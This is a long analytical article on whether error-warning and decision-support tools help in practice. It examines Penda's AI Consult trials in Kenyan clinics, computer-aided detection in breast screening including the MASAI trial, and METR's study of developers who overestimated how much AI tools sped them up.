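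Even after these changes, officers ignored many red alerts. Penda counted the visits in which the model's last check of any part of the record was still red. It also counted them for officers without the tool, because the software checked their records too but hid the results. At the start of the 2025 study, the share of these visits was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing the alerts made little difference. Penda then coached the officers who had the tool, and told them how often they left alerts unresolved and how they ranked among their colleagues. Their share fell to 20%, while the other group's stayed at about 40%.

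### Fewer errors in the records

The 2025 study by Penda and OpenAI compared 57 clinicians whom Penda had randomly assigned to use AI Consult with 49 in the same clinics who did not have it. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although the group sizes in their paper add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, read the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. They rated four parts of each record from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

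| | Reduction in errors with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 11 |
| Tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These figures cover the period from March 2025, when the coaching began. In the month before, the reduction in treatment errors was 4% and not statistically significant. The coaching may explain the difference, but the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap, and Penda was still fixing technical faults in that earlier month.

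The last column shows one treatment error avoided in 14 visits, which means the error rate fell by about 7 percentage points. If that is a 13% reduction, the doctors must have found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary on the study, warns that the unusually high starting rates and the non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions. The high rates also suggest that the doctors counted many errors that would rarely harm patients.

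The doctors often disagreed with one another. When two of them rated the same record, their agreement on whether it contained a treatment error was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But because they did not know who had the tool, their disagreement is more likely to obscure a real difference than to create a false one.

Patients' reports showed no clear benefit. When Penda's staff phoned them eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with AI Consult were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the group without it (p = 0.23). Only about 39% of patients in each group answered. A simple calculation from these figures gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference from 1.1 percentage points in favour of the tool to 0.1 against it, so the calls could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit.

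Patients' behaviour may also be a poor guide to the quality of their treatment. Patients given an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care outside Penda than those given only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that some patients judged the visit by whether they received the medicine they felt they needed. If so, a tool that prevents unnecessary prescriptions could improve treatment while disappointing some patients.

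### What the clinicians thought

All 36 clinicians with AI Consult who answered the survey said it had improved the quality of their care, and 75% of them said the improvement was substantial. Another 21 clinicians with AI Consult didn't answer. If none of them had noticed any improvement, 63% of the whole group would still have reported an improvement, and 47% a substantial one.

The survey was anonymous, which makes flattery less likely. However, Penda had spent weeks promoting the tool, and clinicians with little interest in it were probably less likely to respond. Satisfaction was also weaker than the headline figure, with 42% very satisfied and 58% only somewhat satisfied. One clinician complained of red alerts for prescribing injections to patients who could not keep medicine down, even when the reason was in the notes.

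The clinicians' opinion agrees with the doctors' ratings of the records. But neither shows whether patients recovered sooner.

Clinicians viewed the earlier version even more favourably. Obong'o and colleagues found that clinicians had rated 31% of its answers, and 99.5% of those ratings were a thumbs up. But in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had doctors review 1,469 visits in which clinicians had asked the tool for detailed advice, and in 62% of them the clinicians did not change their notes in response.

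Advice that doesn't change a clinician's plan can still be useful if it confirms a sound one, and some officers told Obong'o and colleagues that they used the tool this way. But the reviewers found that in 25% of the visits, the clinician continued with a potentially harmful plan despite helpful advice from the tool.

### The randomised trial

The 2025 study had too few patients to detect a small difference in recovery, and it followed up fewer than half of them. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, made patients' health the main outcome of a trial at the same company. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients, 9,347 of whom were in the main analysis. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical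 advice but had no role in the research.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and experienced family doctors decided which cases counted as failures. Neither the assistants nor the doctors knew which officers had the tool.

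| | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 2.0% | 2.2% | 0.77 (0.55–1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.77 (0.30–1.94) |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the record | – | – | 1.74 (1.28–2.36) |
| Comprehensive notes | – | – | 1.68 (1.24–2.27) |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the record | – | – | 1.71 (1.25–2.34) |
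| Correct antibiotic use in patients with fever | 46% | 42% | 0.86 (0.48–1.55) |
| Median consultation time | 11 minutes | 11 minutes | – |

The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it does not. An odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another, so 1 means no difference. A ratio of 1.7 for good treatment plans is a considerable improvement. If half the plans were good without the tool, about 63% would be good with it.

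Median consultation times in the trial were the same with and without AI Consult, although consultations were slightly longer overall with the tool. This is reassuring, because in the 2025 study the median was 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without. The difference may have been smaller in the trial partly because the researchers added no incentives to act on the alerts.

### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

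Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool and 94 of 4,654 without it. The raw odds of failure were about 8% higher with the tool, but after adjustment they were 23% lower. Such a reversal can happen when the two groups contain different mixes of clinics.

In an invented example, AI Consult reduces failures by a quarter in each of two clinics. Patients at clinic A are generally sicker, and more of the patients seen with the tool happen to be there.

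| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 60 of 2,000 (3%) |
| Clinic B | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 15 of 2,000 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 75 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

The overall failure rate is higher with the tool, even though the tool lowers the failure rate in each clinic. An adjusted analysis avoids this problem by comparing patients within the same clinic.

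The two groups in the trial had very different mixes of clinics because the researchers randomised officers, not patients. The Zimmerman clinic treated 23% of the patients in the group with the tool and 9% of those in the other group. The Pipeline clinic treated 2% and 13%, respectively. Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers. They do not give the number of failures in each clinic, so the uneven mix is a likely but unconfirmed explanation of the reversal.

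The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it is based on only 196 failures, about 12 per clinic. The estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the statistical model pulls a clinic's estimate towards the overall average when that clinic has little data.

News reports on the trial could leave readers with opposite impressions. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave only the raw failure rates of 2.2% and 2.0%. The 23% is a reduction in the adjusted odds of failure, but the number of failures was slightly higher with the tool.

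### How much benefit is still possible

The interval for the adjusted odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08. For a clinic where treatment fails for 2% of patients without the tool, these limits correspond to failure rates of about 1.1% and 2.2% with it. The data are compatible with almost halving the number of failures and with slightly increasing it.

Agweyu and colleagues also estimated the difference directly, at 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. They conclude that any benefit is probably modest, and for an individual patient it is. But Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so if the estimate were right and applied to all of them, the tool would prevent 2,000 treatment failures a year. The language model costs about 4 US cents per patient.

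The article's summary states that AI Consult "did not reduce treatment failure", which is stronger than the results justify. The researchers planned the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, but very few medical tools have that large an effect across every kind of illness. By a standard calculation, a trial would need well over 30,000 patients to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5%.

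Penda had decided to keep the tool before the trial ended. Robert Korom, its chief medical officer, told TIME after the 2025 study that "we probably wouldn't want our clinicians to be completely without this". Keeping an inexpensive tool with no clear sign of harm is reasonable, but the evidence that it helps patients is still weak.

### A thousand red alerts

The trial's doctors also examined 1,000 red alerts and how the officers responded. They judged the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases and mostly so in another 42.4%. They considered it at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2% and were neutral about the rest.

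The officers fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow 23.2%. The doctors thought that the officers' decisions about the advice were justified in only 28.4% of cases. They must therefore have disapproved of at least 521 of the 805 decisions to follow the advice partly or not at all, even if they disapproved of every decision to follow it fully. The trial may have found no clear benefit for patients partly because officers acted on only part of good advice.

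The 92% approval rate is similar to precision but not quite the same, because advice to record a missing detail can be safe and appropriate even if the patient's treatment was already right. The rate also doesn't measure recall, since the doctors looked only at cases where the model had raised a red alert.

If clinicians followed more of the tool's advice, they would also follow more of its bad advice. In the review of the earlier version, Agweyu and colleagues found harmful recommendations in 115 of the 1,469 visits, and clinicians at least partly followed them in 67 of those 115 visits (58%). By contrast, the tool helped reduce the risk in only 22% of the visits in which the clinician's first notes contained a safety problem.

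These figures don't fairly compare how clinicians responded to good and bad advice, though they seem to show a preference for the bad. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, in most of them the model had overlooked or endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A clinician could "follow" such advice by doing nothing, but had to change the plan to follow a good warning. The larger danger may be false reassurance, which also causes many automation bias errors.

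### Better records or better care?

The doctors in both studies judged care from the written record, which is also what AI Consult checks. Suppose an officer listens to a child's chest, hears nothing unusual and does not write it down. AI Consult flags that the record has no chest examination, and the officer types "chest clear". The record is now more complete, and a doctor may give it a higher score, even though the child received the same care.

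Several findings suggest this explains part of the improvement. By the end of the 2025 study, typical notes were about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. The largest reduction in errors was in history and examination, where ratings depend heavily on how much the officer writes down. Officers in the trial could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so the doctors may sometimes have been rating GPT-4o's wording. Penda's coaching in the 2025 study also rewarded officers for clearing red alerts, which they could sometimes do by adding a sentence.

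Korom and colleagues raise a similar concern about AI raters. When they used GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, to rate the records, its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the doctors' ratings. The records may have improved most on the points that language models check, because a language model had already checked them.

Some of the improvement probably reached patients. In the 2025 study, doctors found fewer inappropriate medicines in the group with AI Consult, and a changed prescription usually means the patient takes something different. In the trial, spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool. But the researchers had not planned that analysis, and officers may have chosen cheaper antibiotics that were no better.

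The trial's more specific measures of care did not improve. Officers with the tool were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly for fever, and the interval excludes an improvement as large as the one in the rated treatment plans. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that prescribing antibiotics for fever may be too ingrained a habit for the tool to change. The diagnosis of high blood pressure, the referral of malnourished children and the use of malaria drugs did not improve significantly either, but some of these groups were tiny (only 59 patients received malaria drugs).

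Researchers could distinguish better care from better records by observing consultations or by sending trained actors to the clinics to describe a fixed set of symptoms. They would then know what the officer asked, examined and prescribed without relying on the notes.

### Why rare outcomes are hard to shift

Better treatment may have little effect on an outcome that occurs in only 2% of patients. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, told the University of Birmingham that many conditions in primary care get better by themselves. A patient with a cold will usually recover with or without an unnecessary antibiotic.

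A tool can prevent many treatment errors and still prevent few treatment failures, as a rough calculation shows. In the 2025 study, AI Consult prevented about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits. Suppose that one error in 50 leads to a treatment failure. Preventing 72 errors would then prevent about 1.4 failures, lowering the failure rate from 20 per 1,000 to 18.6. A trial would need more than 300,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting that difference. The one in 50 is invented, but the true figure cannot be very high, because doctors found treatment errors in more than half of all visits and treatment failed in only about 2%.

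Agweyu and colleagues offer further explanations. Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, so it may have had less room for improvement than other clinics. Patients' recovery also depends on what happens at home. Officers with and without the tool worked in the same buildings and could learn from one another. One clinician in the 2025 survey mentioned such a "ripple effect" on colleagues' notes.

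Earlier experience with the tool may also have reduced the difference. The trial began at the same company four days after the 2025 study ended. During that study, the share of visits in which the model's first check was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI Consult. This suggests they had learned to avoid some problems, or at least to avoid triggering some alerts. If some of them joined the trial's comparison group, they may have kept those habits.

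### A caught heart defect

Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, described one of the tool's successes to NPR. A four-month-old boy came in with a fever and a stuffy nose, and Njeri thought he had a cold. A yellow alert advised checking his heart because his pulse was fast. Njeri said the boy would have gone home without the alert. Njeri heard a whoosh through the stethoscope that suggested a heart defect, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment.

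There is no reason to doubt this account, and the catch may have been very important for the boy. It is also the kind of case a clinician remembers when asked whether a tool is useful. Njeri was more measured about the recommendations in general, describing them as helpful about half the time and seldom wrong.

Every clinician could have a story about such a catch even if catches were too rare to affect the average. At the pace of the 2025 study, a clinician sees roughly 1,800 patients a year. If each of the trial's officers with the tool made one such catch a year, there would be about 50 catches, but only one patient in 1,800 would benefit. The trial was designed to detect a benefit for one patient in 100. It might not have counted this boy, because a baby with an undiagnosed heart defect can recover from a cold and seem well 14 days later.

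## Computer-aided detection in mammography

In breast screening, as in Nairobi's clinics, the event that matters most is rare. About 5 in every 1,000 women who attend have cancer, and a radiologist has to pick out their mammograms from hundreds that look normal or only slightly odd. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious spots on the images so that the radiologist looks at them again. By 2016, over 92% of American facilities with digital mammography used it. Far more radiologists thought it helped find cancers than thought it did not. But two large studies of routine practice found no measurable improvement in cancer detection, and one found a sharp rise in false alarms.

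### Approval, payment and adoption

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first such software for mammograms in 1998. It puts one symbol on possible masses and another on tiny specks of calcium, which can be an early sign of cancer. Nover, Jagtap and colleagues (2009), in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, describe the procedure that the FDA requires. The radiologist first reads the mammogram without the marks, then looks at them and decides which, if any, are right. If the radiologist has already found something suspicious, the absence of a mark is no reason to drop it. Radiologists who follow this procedure exactly may call back more women for further tests because of the marks, but never fewer. (They refer to a call-back as a "recall", which has nothing to do with recall as a measure of software.)

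Radiologists used computer-aided detection for less than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001 (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*). In 2002 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, raised its payment for the software, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. By 2015 Medicare paid about $7 per examination and many private insurers paid over $20, which added up to more than $400 million a year. Double reading, in which a second radiologist reads the mammogram, is common in Europe but brought American clinics no extra payment.

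Rao, Levin and colleagues (2010), in *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?*, concluded from Medicare records that radiologists had "embraced" computer-aided detection "in an effort to improve cancer detection". But these records show how often clinics used the software, not why. A clinic could collect the fee for using it even if its radiologists dismissed every mark. Payment was probably not the only reason clinics used it, because they were also replacing film with digital images, which made the software easier to use.

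Unfavourable research had little effect on adoption. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* (Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker, 2019) cites telephone surveys in which 91.4% of digital facilities used the software in 2008, 90.2% in 2011 and 92.3% in 2016. Radiology Business reported that the survey researchers had thought the share might fall after several negative studies.

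### Why nearly every mark is false

Suppose that 5 women in 1,000 have cancer and that the software puts three marks on each woman's images, or 3,000 marks per 1,000 women. A standard mammogram shows each breast from two angles, so even if the software marks all five cancers in both views, only 10 marks are correct. Its precision is then about 0.3%.

Radiologists therefore have to dismiss almost every mark. In one study that Nover and colleagues cite, radiologists dismissed 97.4% of the marks. If they acted on even one mark in ten, they might call back up to 300 women in 1,000, whereas American radiologists normally call back about 90.

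The software could still be useful despite such low precision, because dismissing a mark takes little time. Lehman and colleagues calculate that under the most optimistic assumption, that the software helps radiologists find 20% more cancers, they would find one more cancer per 1,000 women, and the software would make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. Masud and colleagues describe a study of five radiologists in which checking the marks added 23 seconds, or 19%, to each case. That comes to about six and a half hours per 1,000 women, which seems reasonable for finding a cancer that the radiologist would have missed. But the software is worth that time only if radiologists can recognize the one mark that shows a missed cancer among thousands of false ones.

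### Promising early studies

Early studies suggested that computer-aided detection could help radiologists find more cancers. In 2001, Freer and Ulissey reported on 12,860 women whose mammograms radiologists had read first without the computer's marks and then with them. According to Nover and colleagues, the marks raised the share of women called back from 6.5% to 7.7% and the number of cancers found from 41 to 49. That is about 19 extra call-backs for each extra cancer, roughly the same ratio as without the marks.

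The weakness of this design is that the radiologists knew they would see the software's marks after their first reading. If that made them a little less careful on the first reading, the software got the credit for cancers they would otherwise have found themselves. Measuring this effect would require comparing them with radiologists who never saw any marks.

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues, 2003) tested the software on cancers that radiologists had missed. Nineteen radiologists read mammograms from 120 women whom an Italian screening programme had cleared, 31 of whom developed cancer within two years. They read the mammograms without the software's marks, then again with them one or two weeks later. The share of cancers they caught (sensitivity) rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, but the share of healthy women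 they would have called back also rose, from 16.9% to 23.9%.

Both increases depend heavily on how the researchers counted. They assumed that marks could only add call-backs, so they kept every suspicion from the first reading and added new ones from the second only if the software had marked the case. Radiologists do not always judge the same image the same way twice, so giving them two chances to call a woman back would raise both figures even if the marks had no effect, especially as the software had marked 82% of the healthy cases.

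The method also did not account for suspicions that disappeared on the second reading. The software failed to mark about half of the cancers. Radiologists suspected cancer in 77 of 304 readings of those cases without the software's printouts, but in only 31 with them. If the researchers had counted the second readings as made, sensitivity with the software would have been at most about 34%, hardly better than without it.

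Even if the ten-point gain is accurate, it applies only to a selected set of missed cancers. Ciatto and colleagues estimated that the software would raise the sensitivity of the whole screening programme by about 0.9 percentage points, because most cancers are either easy to find without help or invisible on the mammogram.

A later test with less difficult cases also found little benefit. In *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* (Jung, Kang and colleagues, 2014), seven breast specialists and 13 trainees in South Korea read 100 cases, 30 of them cancers. The specialists' sensitivity was 81.1% without the software and 84.3% with it, and the trainees' was 75.4% without it and 78.0% with it. Neither difference was significant. Both groups read faster with the marks, unlike the five radiologists described by Masud and colleagues. The marks' effect on reading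 time may depend on whether people use them as a second check or as a guide to where to look.

### Results in routine practice

Test conditions could make the software look more useful than it is in daily work. A quarter of the women in the Italian test developed cancer, compared with about one in 200 in ordinary screening, and the radiologists knew they were taking part in a test. Two large American studies instead used records from ordinary screening, linked to cancer registries that showed which women were diagnosed with cancer within a year.

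A 2007 study by Joshua Fenton and colleagues covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities introduced computer-aided detection software during that time, so the researchers could compare those facilities' results before and after, and with results from the 36 that never had it. Lehman and colleagues later examined 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists used the software for about four fifths of these mammograms.

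| | Fenton: before software | Fenton: after | Lehman: without software | Lehman: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught (sensitivity) | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Healthy women cleared (specificity) | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Women called back | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

In the 2007 study, the facilities called back about 31 more women per 1,000 after they introduced the software, and biopsies rose by about a fifth, but the number of cancers found hardly changed. In an editorial quoted in MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy*, the radiologist Ferris Hall called the results surprising and disappointing.

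These results did not rule out a benefit. Only 156 women in the period with the software had cancer, so the true sensitivity could have been anywhere from about 77% to 89%. The facilities had also used the software for only 18 months on average, and radiologists may need time to learn which marks to ignore. This could explain why false alarms rose less in Fenton and colleagues' larger 2011 study. According to NEJM Clinician, that study covered 1.6 million mammograms, and call-backs at facilities that introduced the software rose only from 8.4% to 8.9%, with no change in sensitivity.

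Lehman and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the benefit was small at best. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the women, the odds ratio for catching a cancer with the software was 0.81, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 1.10. If radiologists catch 87.3% of cancers without the software, that interval means they would catch between about 80% and 88% with it. An improvement of more than about one percentage point is therefore unlikely, unless the two sets of mammograms differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. For instance, clinics may have used the software more often for hard-to-read mammograms. Excluding each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the result.

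Radiologists found more ductal carcinoma in situ with the software (1.2 cases per 1,000, against 0.9 without it), but not more invasive cancers. In ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some cases would never become dangerous, so finding more of them is not clearly a benefit.

A large randomised trial in Britain looked more favourable, but it made a different comparison. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) compared one reader who had the software with two readers who did not, among 31,057 women. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* reported that the single reader performed comparably. The trial suggests that a clinic with too few radiologists might replace the second reader with software, but most American clinics used only one reader. It cannot show what the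 marks add to one reader's work, because no group had a single reader without the software.

### Dismissed marks and unmarked cancers

Radiologists often dismissed correct marks, so the software could mark most visible cancers and still not help. Eleven of the cancers in the Italian test had been clearly visible on the original mammogram, and the software marked ten of them. Yet radiologists using the software caught these 11 cancers in only 62.6% of readings, so they must have passed over the cancer in at least three in ten readings where it was marked. This resembles the alert fatigue that Penda tried to avoid, although some of the marked spots may have looked harmless.

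Radiologists also seem to find it hard to judge how much a disease's rarity lowers the value of a positive result. In the experiment by Branch and colleagues, the cancer rate was either 5 or 50 in 1,000, but this difference had no significant effect on the radiologists' estimates, which were generally too high. In the clinic, where they can see the image, they evidently trust the marks less, since they dismiss nearly all of them.

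Unmarked cancers may be the greater danger. The drop from 77 to 31 suspicions in the Italian test may be a case of automation bias. Lehman and colleagues cite another large test in which radiologists were less likely to judge a visible mass abnormal if the software had not marked it. The FDA's procedure should prevent this, but a radiologist with only a faint suspicion may dismiss it when no mark appears.

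The same thing may have happened in routine practice. Lehman and colleagues looked separately at 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without. These radiologists caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the researchers advise caution because it comes from a subgroup. Half of these radiologists used the software for at least 93% of their mammograms, so the few they read without it may have been unusual.

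### What radiologists thought

*Radiologists' Perceptions of Computer Aided Detection Versus Double Reading for Mammography Interpretation* (Onega et al., 2010) analysed 257 radiologists' answers to a postal survey sent in 2006 and 2007, around the time of the first Fenton study. The response rate was 71%, which is high for this kind of survey.

| Share who agreed that it | Software | Double reading |
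|---|---|---|
| Improves cancer detection | 55% | 74% |
| Increases the call-back rate | 65% | 50% |
| Reassures radiologists | 65% | 81% |
| Reassures patients | 74% | 73% |
| Takes too much time | 16% | 71% |
| Improves profitability | 44% | 2% |

Just over half of the radiologists believed in a benefit that the large studies did not find, 6% disagreed, and the rest were neutral. However, most seem to have noticed the false alarms, since the article's table indicates that they thought the software raised the call-back rate. The article's summary says instead that 65% thought the software lowered it, and Ridley (2010), in *Many radiologists favor double reading over mammo CAD*, repeats this. The table is more likely to be right, because it gives the wording of the statement and most early studies had found an increase.

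Radiologists could easily count their extra call-backs, but they had no way of knowing how many cancers they would have found without the software. A radiologist who reads screening mammograms for 2,000 women a year can expect about ten of them to have cancer. Even the optimistic estimate of one extra cancer found per 1,000 women would mean only two more a year. The radiologist may well remember both, but would not learn of a cancer they missed because the software did not mark it until the woman was later diagnosed, if at all.

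The survey also shows why adoption is a poor measure of perceived value. Radiologists thought more highly of double reading than of the software, but 64% used the software for most of their screening mammograms and fewer than 5% used double reading for most of theirs. The software was quicker and brought in money. Onega told Ridley that radiologists' views might affect "how they are used, more than whether they are used".

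Some radiologists probably valued the reassurance itself. More radiologists thought the software reassured radiologists than thought it improved detection. In the study where five radiologists read 267 cases, the marks raised their confidence in 38 cases and lowered it in 21, but changed their conclusion in only five cases.

In a 2015 commentary (adapted by MDedge) on the results of Lehman and colleagues, Fenton urged Congress to end Medicare's coverage of computer-aided detection software. Fenton also urged society to hold back broad investment in new medical technology until large studies had shown that it worked.

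### Current AI and the MASAI trial

Newer AI has done better in the kind of trial Fenton wanted. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to ordinary double reading or screening with AI. In its earlier results, screening with AI found 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading by 44%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

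*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a significant difference (p = 0.031). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the AI did not cause more false alarms.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to consider AI acceptable if it raised the rate by less than 20%, and the interval excludes a rise that large. The trial therefore shows that AI was not much worse on this measure, but it does not show that AI was better. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results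 in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless reported that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years.

Error warnings alone did not produce these gains. The AI highlighted suspicious spots for the radiologists, as the older software does, but it also gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read the low-risk examinations and two read the high-risk ones, whereas two normally read every examination.

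Suppose that six of 1,000 women have cancer, and the AI puts 100 women, including five of those six, in the high-risk group. If two radiologists read each mammogram in that group and one reads each of the other 900, they do 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, or 45% fewer. One in 20 women in the high-risk group has cancer, compared with one in 900 in the rest. A highlight in the high-risk group is therefore much more likely to be right than one of the old software's marks, so radiologists have good reason to examine it closely.

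MASAI cannot show how much of the improvement came from the highlights, the sorting or the extra attention that high-risk women received. To measure the effect of the highlights alone, researchers could sort the examinations in both groups and show the highlights in only one.

AI can help by sorting patients, even when it gives radiologists no marks to check. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, describes the ScreenTrustMRI trial, in which AI picked out women who had a clear mammogram but a high predicted risk of cancer. Among these women, "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as common in those who had an additional MRI scan. The AI only chose who should have the scan, which then found the cancers.

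England's National Health Service has begun recruiting for a much larger trial of AI in breast screening and will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the £10 million programme will last three years.

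## Developers' estimates of their own speed

Radiologists had no way of knowing how many cancers they would have found without the software's marks. People can also be wrong about whether a tool saves them time, even though time seems easier to judge. Some of the clearest evidence comes from AI coding tools in general. These tools mostly write and edit code rather than point out mistakes, but they are relevant to error warnings because researchers have directly compared developers' estimates of the time saved with the time the work took.

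In an early-2025 trial, experienced developers took about 19% longer when they used AI, but believed it had cut their working time by 20%. Current tools are far better, so the slowdown does not describe them, but the trial still shows how wrong people can be about their own speed.

### How the trial worked

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the trial between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 developers worked on large open-source programs, which anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers had contributed to these programs for five years on average and knew them very well.

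Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. If so, the developer could choose any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial covered 246 tasks of about two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

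The developers defined every task before the coin flip. This matters because AI can make people look more productive without saving time, for example by leading them to write longer code or split one change into several. The developers noted how long they spent on each task, including any changes a reviewer asked for, and usually recorded their screens.

### What developers believed and what happened

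| | Change in time per task when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it. Afterwards they thought they had needed about 80, but the measured effect corresponds to 119 minutes.

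The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times, both for tasks with AI (0.64) and for tasks without it (0.59). But they were wrong about the difference AI made, even though the task times they had recorded themselves contained evidence of a slowdown.

A single developer could hardly have noticed the slowdown from their own task times. Each developer completed about 15 tasks on average, eight or nine with AI and about seven without, and the times varied widely even after allowing for how long each task was expected to take. By a rough calculation, if AI made no difference, one developer's tasks with AI could easily appear to take anywhere from half as long to almost twice as long as the others. A developer therefore could not tell a 20% saving from a 19% slowdown with so few tasks. But chance alone would make some developers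 too optimistic and others too pessimistic, so it does not explain why they were far too optimistic on average.

Developers may notice the time AI saves more easily than the time it adds. Becker and colleagues labelled what developers were doing in 74 of the screen recordings. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing instructions for the AI, waiting for its output and checking the result. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Reading and rejecting a suggestion takes time, as does reading and rejecting a false error warning.

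Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken easier work for faster work. The researchers found unclear evidence on whether developers gave up speed for ease. They did find signs that optimism about AI contributed to the slowdown, since developers were free to work without it but those who overestimated its usefulness had little reason to do so.

Becker and colleagues think the setting also mattered. The developers already knew their programs thoroughly, while the AI handled very large codebases and unwritten conventions poorly. The researchers say their results are compatible with large time savings on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

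### How large was the slowdown?

METR published the time for each task, so others could check the result. Lijo (2026) reproduced the 19% figure exactly in *Counting the Bandages*, then showed that other reasonable calculations give different answers.

| Change in time with AI (95% interval) | Adjusted for forecast difficulty | Not adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Typical proportional change | +18.8% (−0.2 to +41.6) | +23.0% (+0.8 to +50.0) |
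| Change in total hours | +24.0% (+0.4 to +53.2) | +33.7% (+8.7 to +64.4) |

The adjustment matters because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder. Developers had forecast that these tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, and the others 106. Without an adjustment, some of the extra time due to difficulty would be mistaken for an effect of AI.

The rows differ because one measures the typical change in task time and the other measures the change in total time. If two tasks each take 60 minutes without AI, and AI halves the time for one and doubles it for the other, the typical proportional change (the geometric mean) is zero, because halving and doubling cancel out. But the total, which matters to an employer who pays by the hour, rises from 120 minutes to 150, an increase of 25%. In the trial, times varied more with AI than without it, so a few very long tasks raised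 the total by a larger percentage than the typical change.

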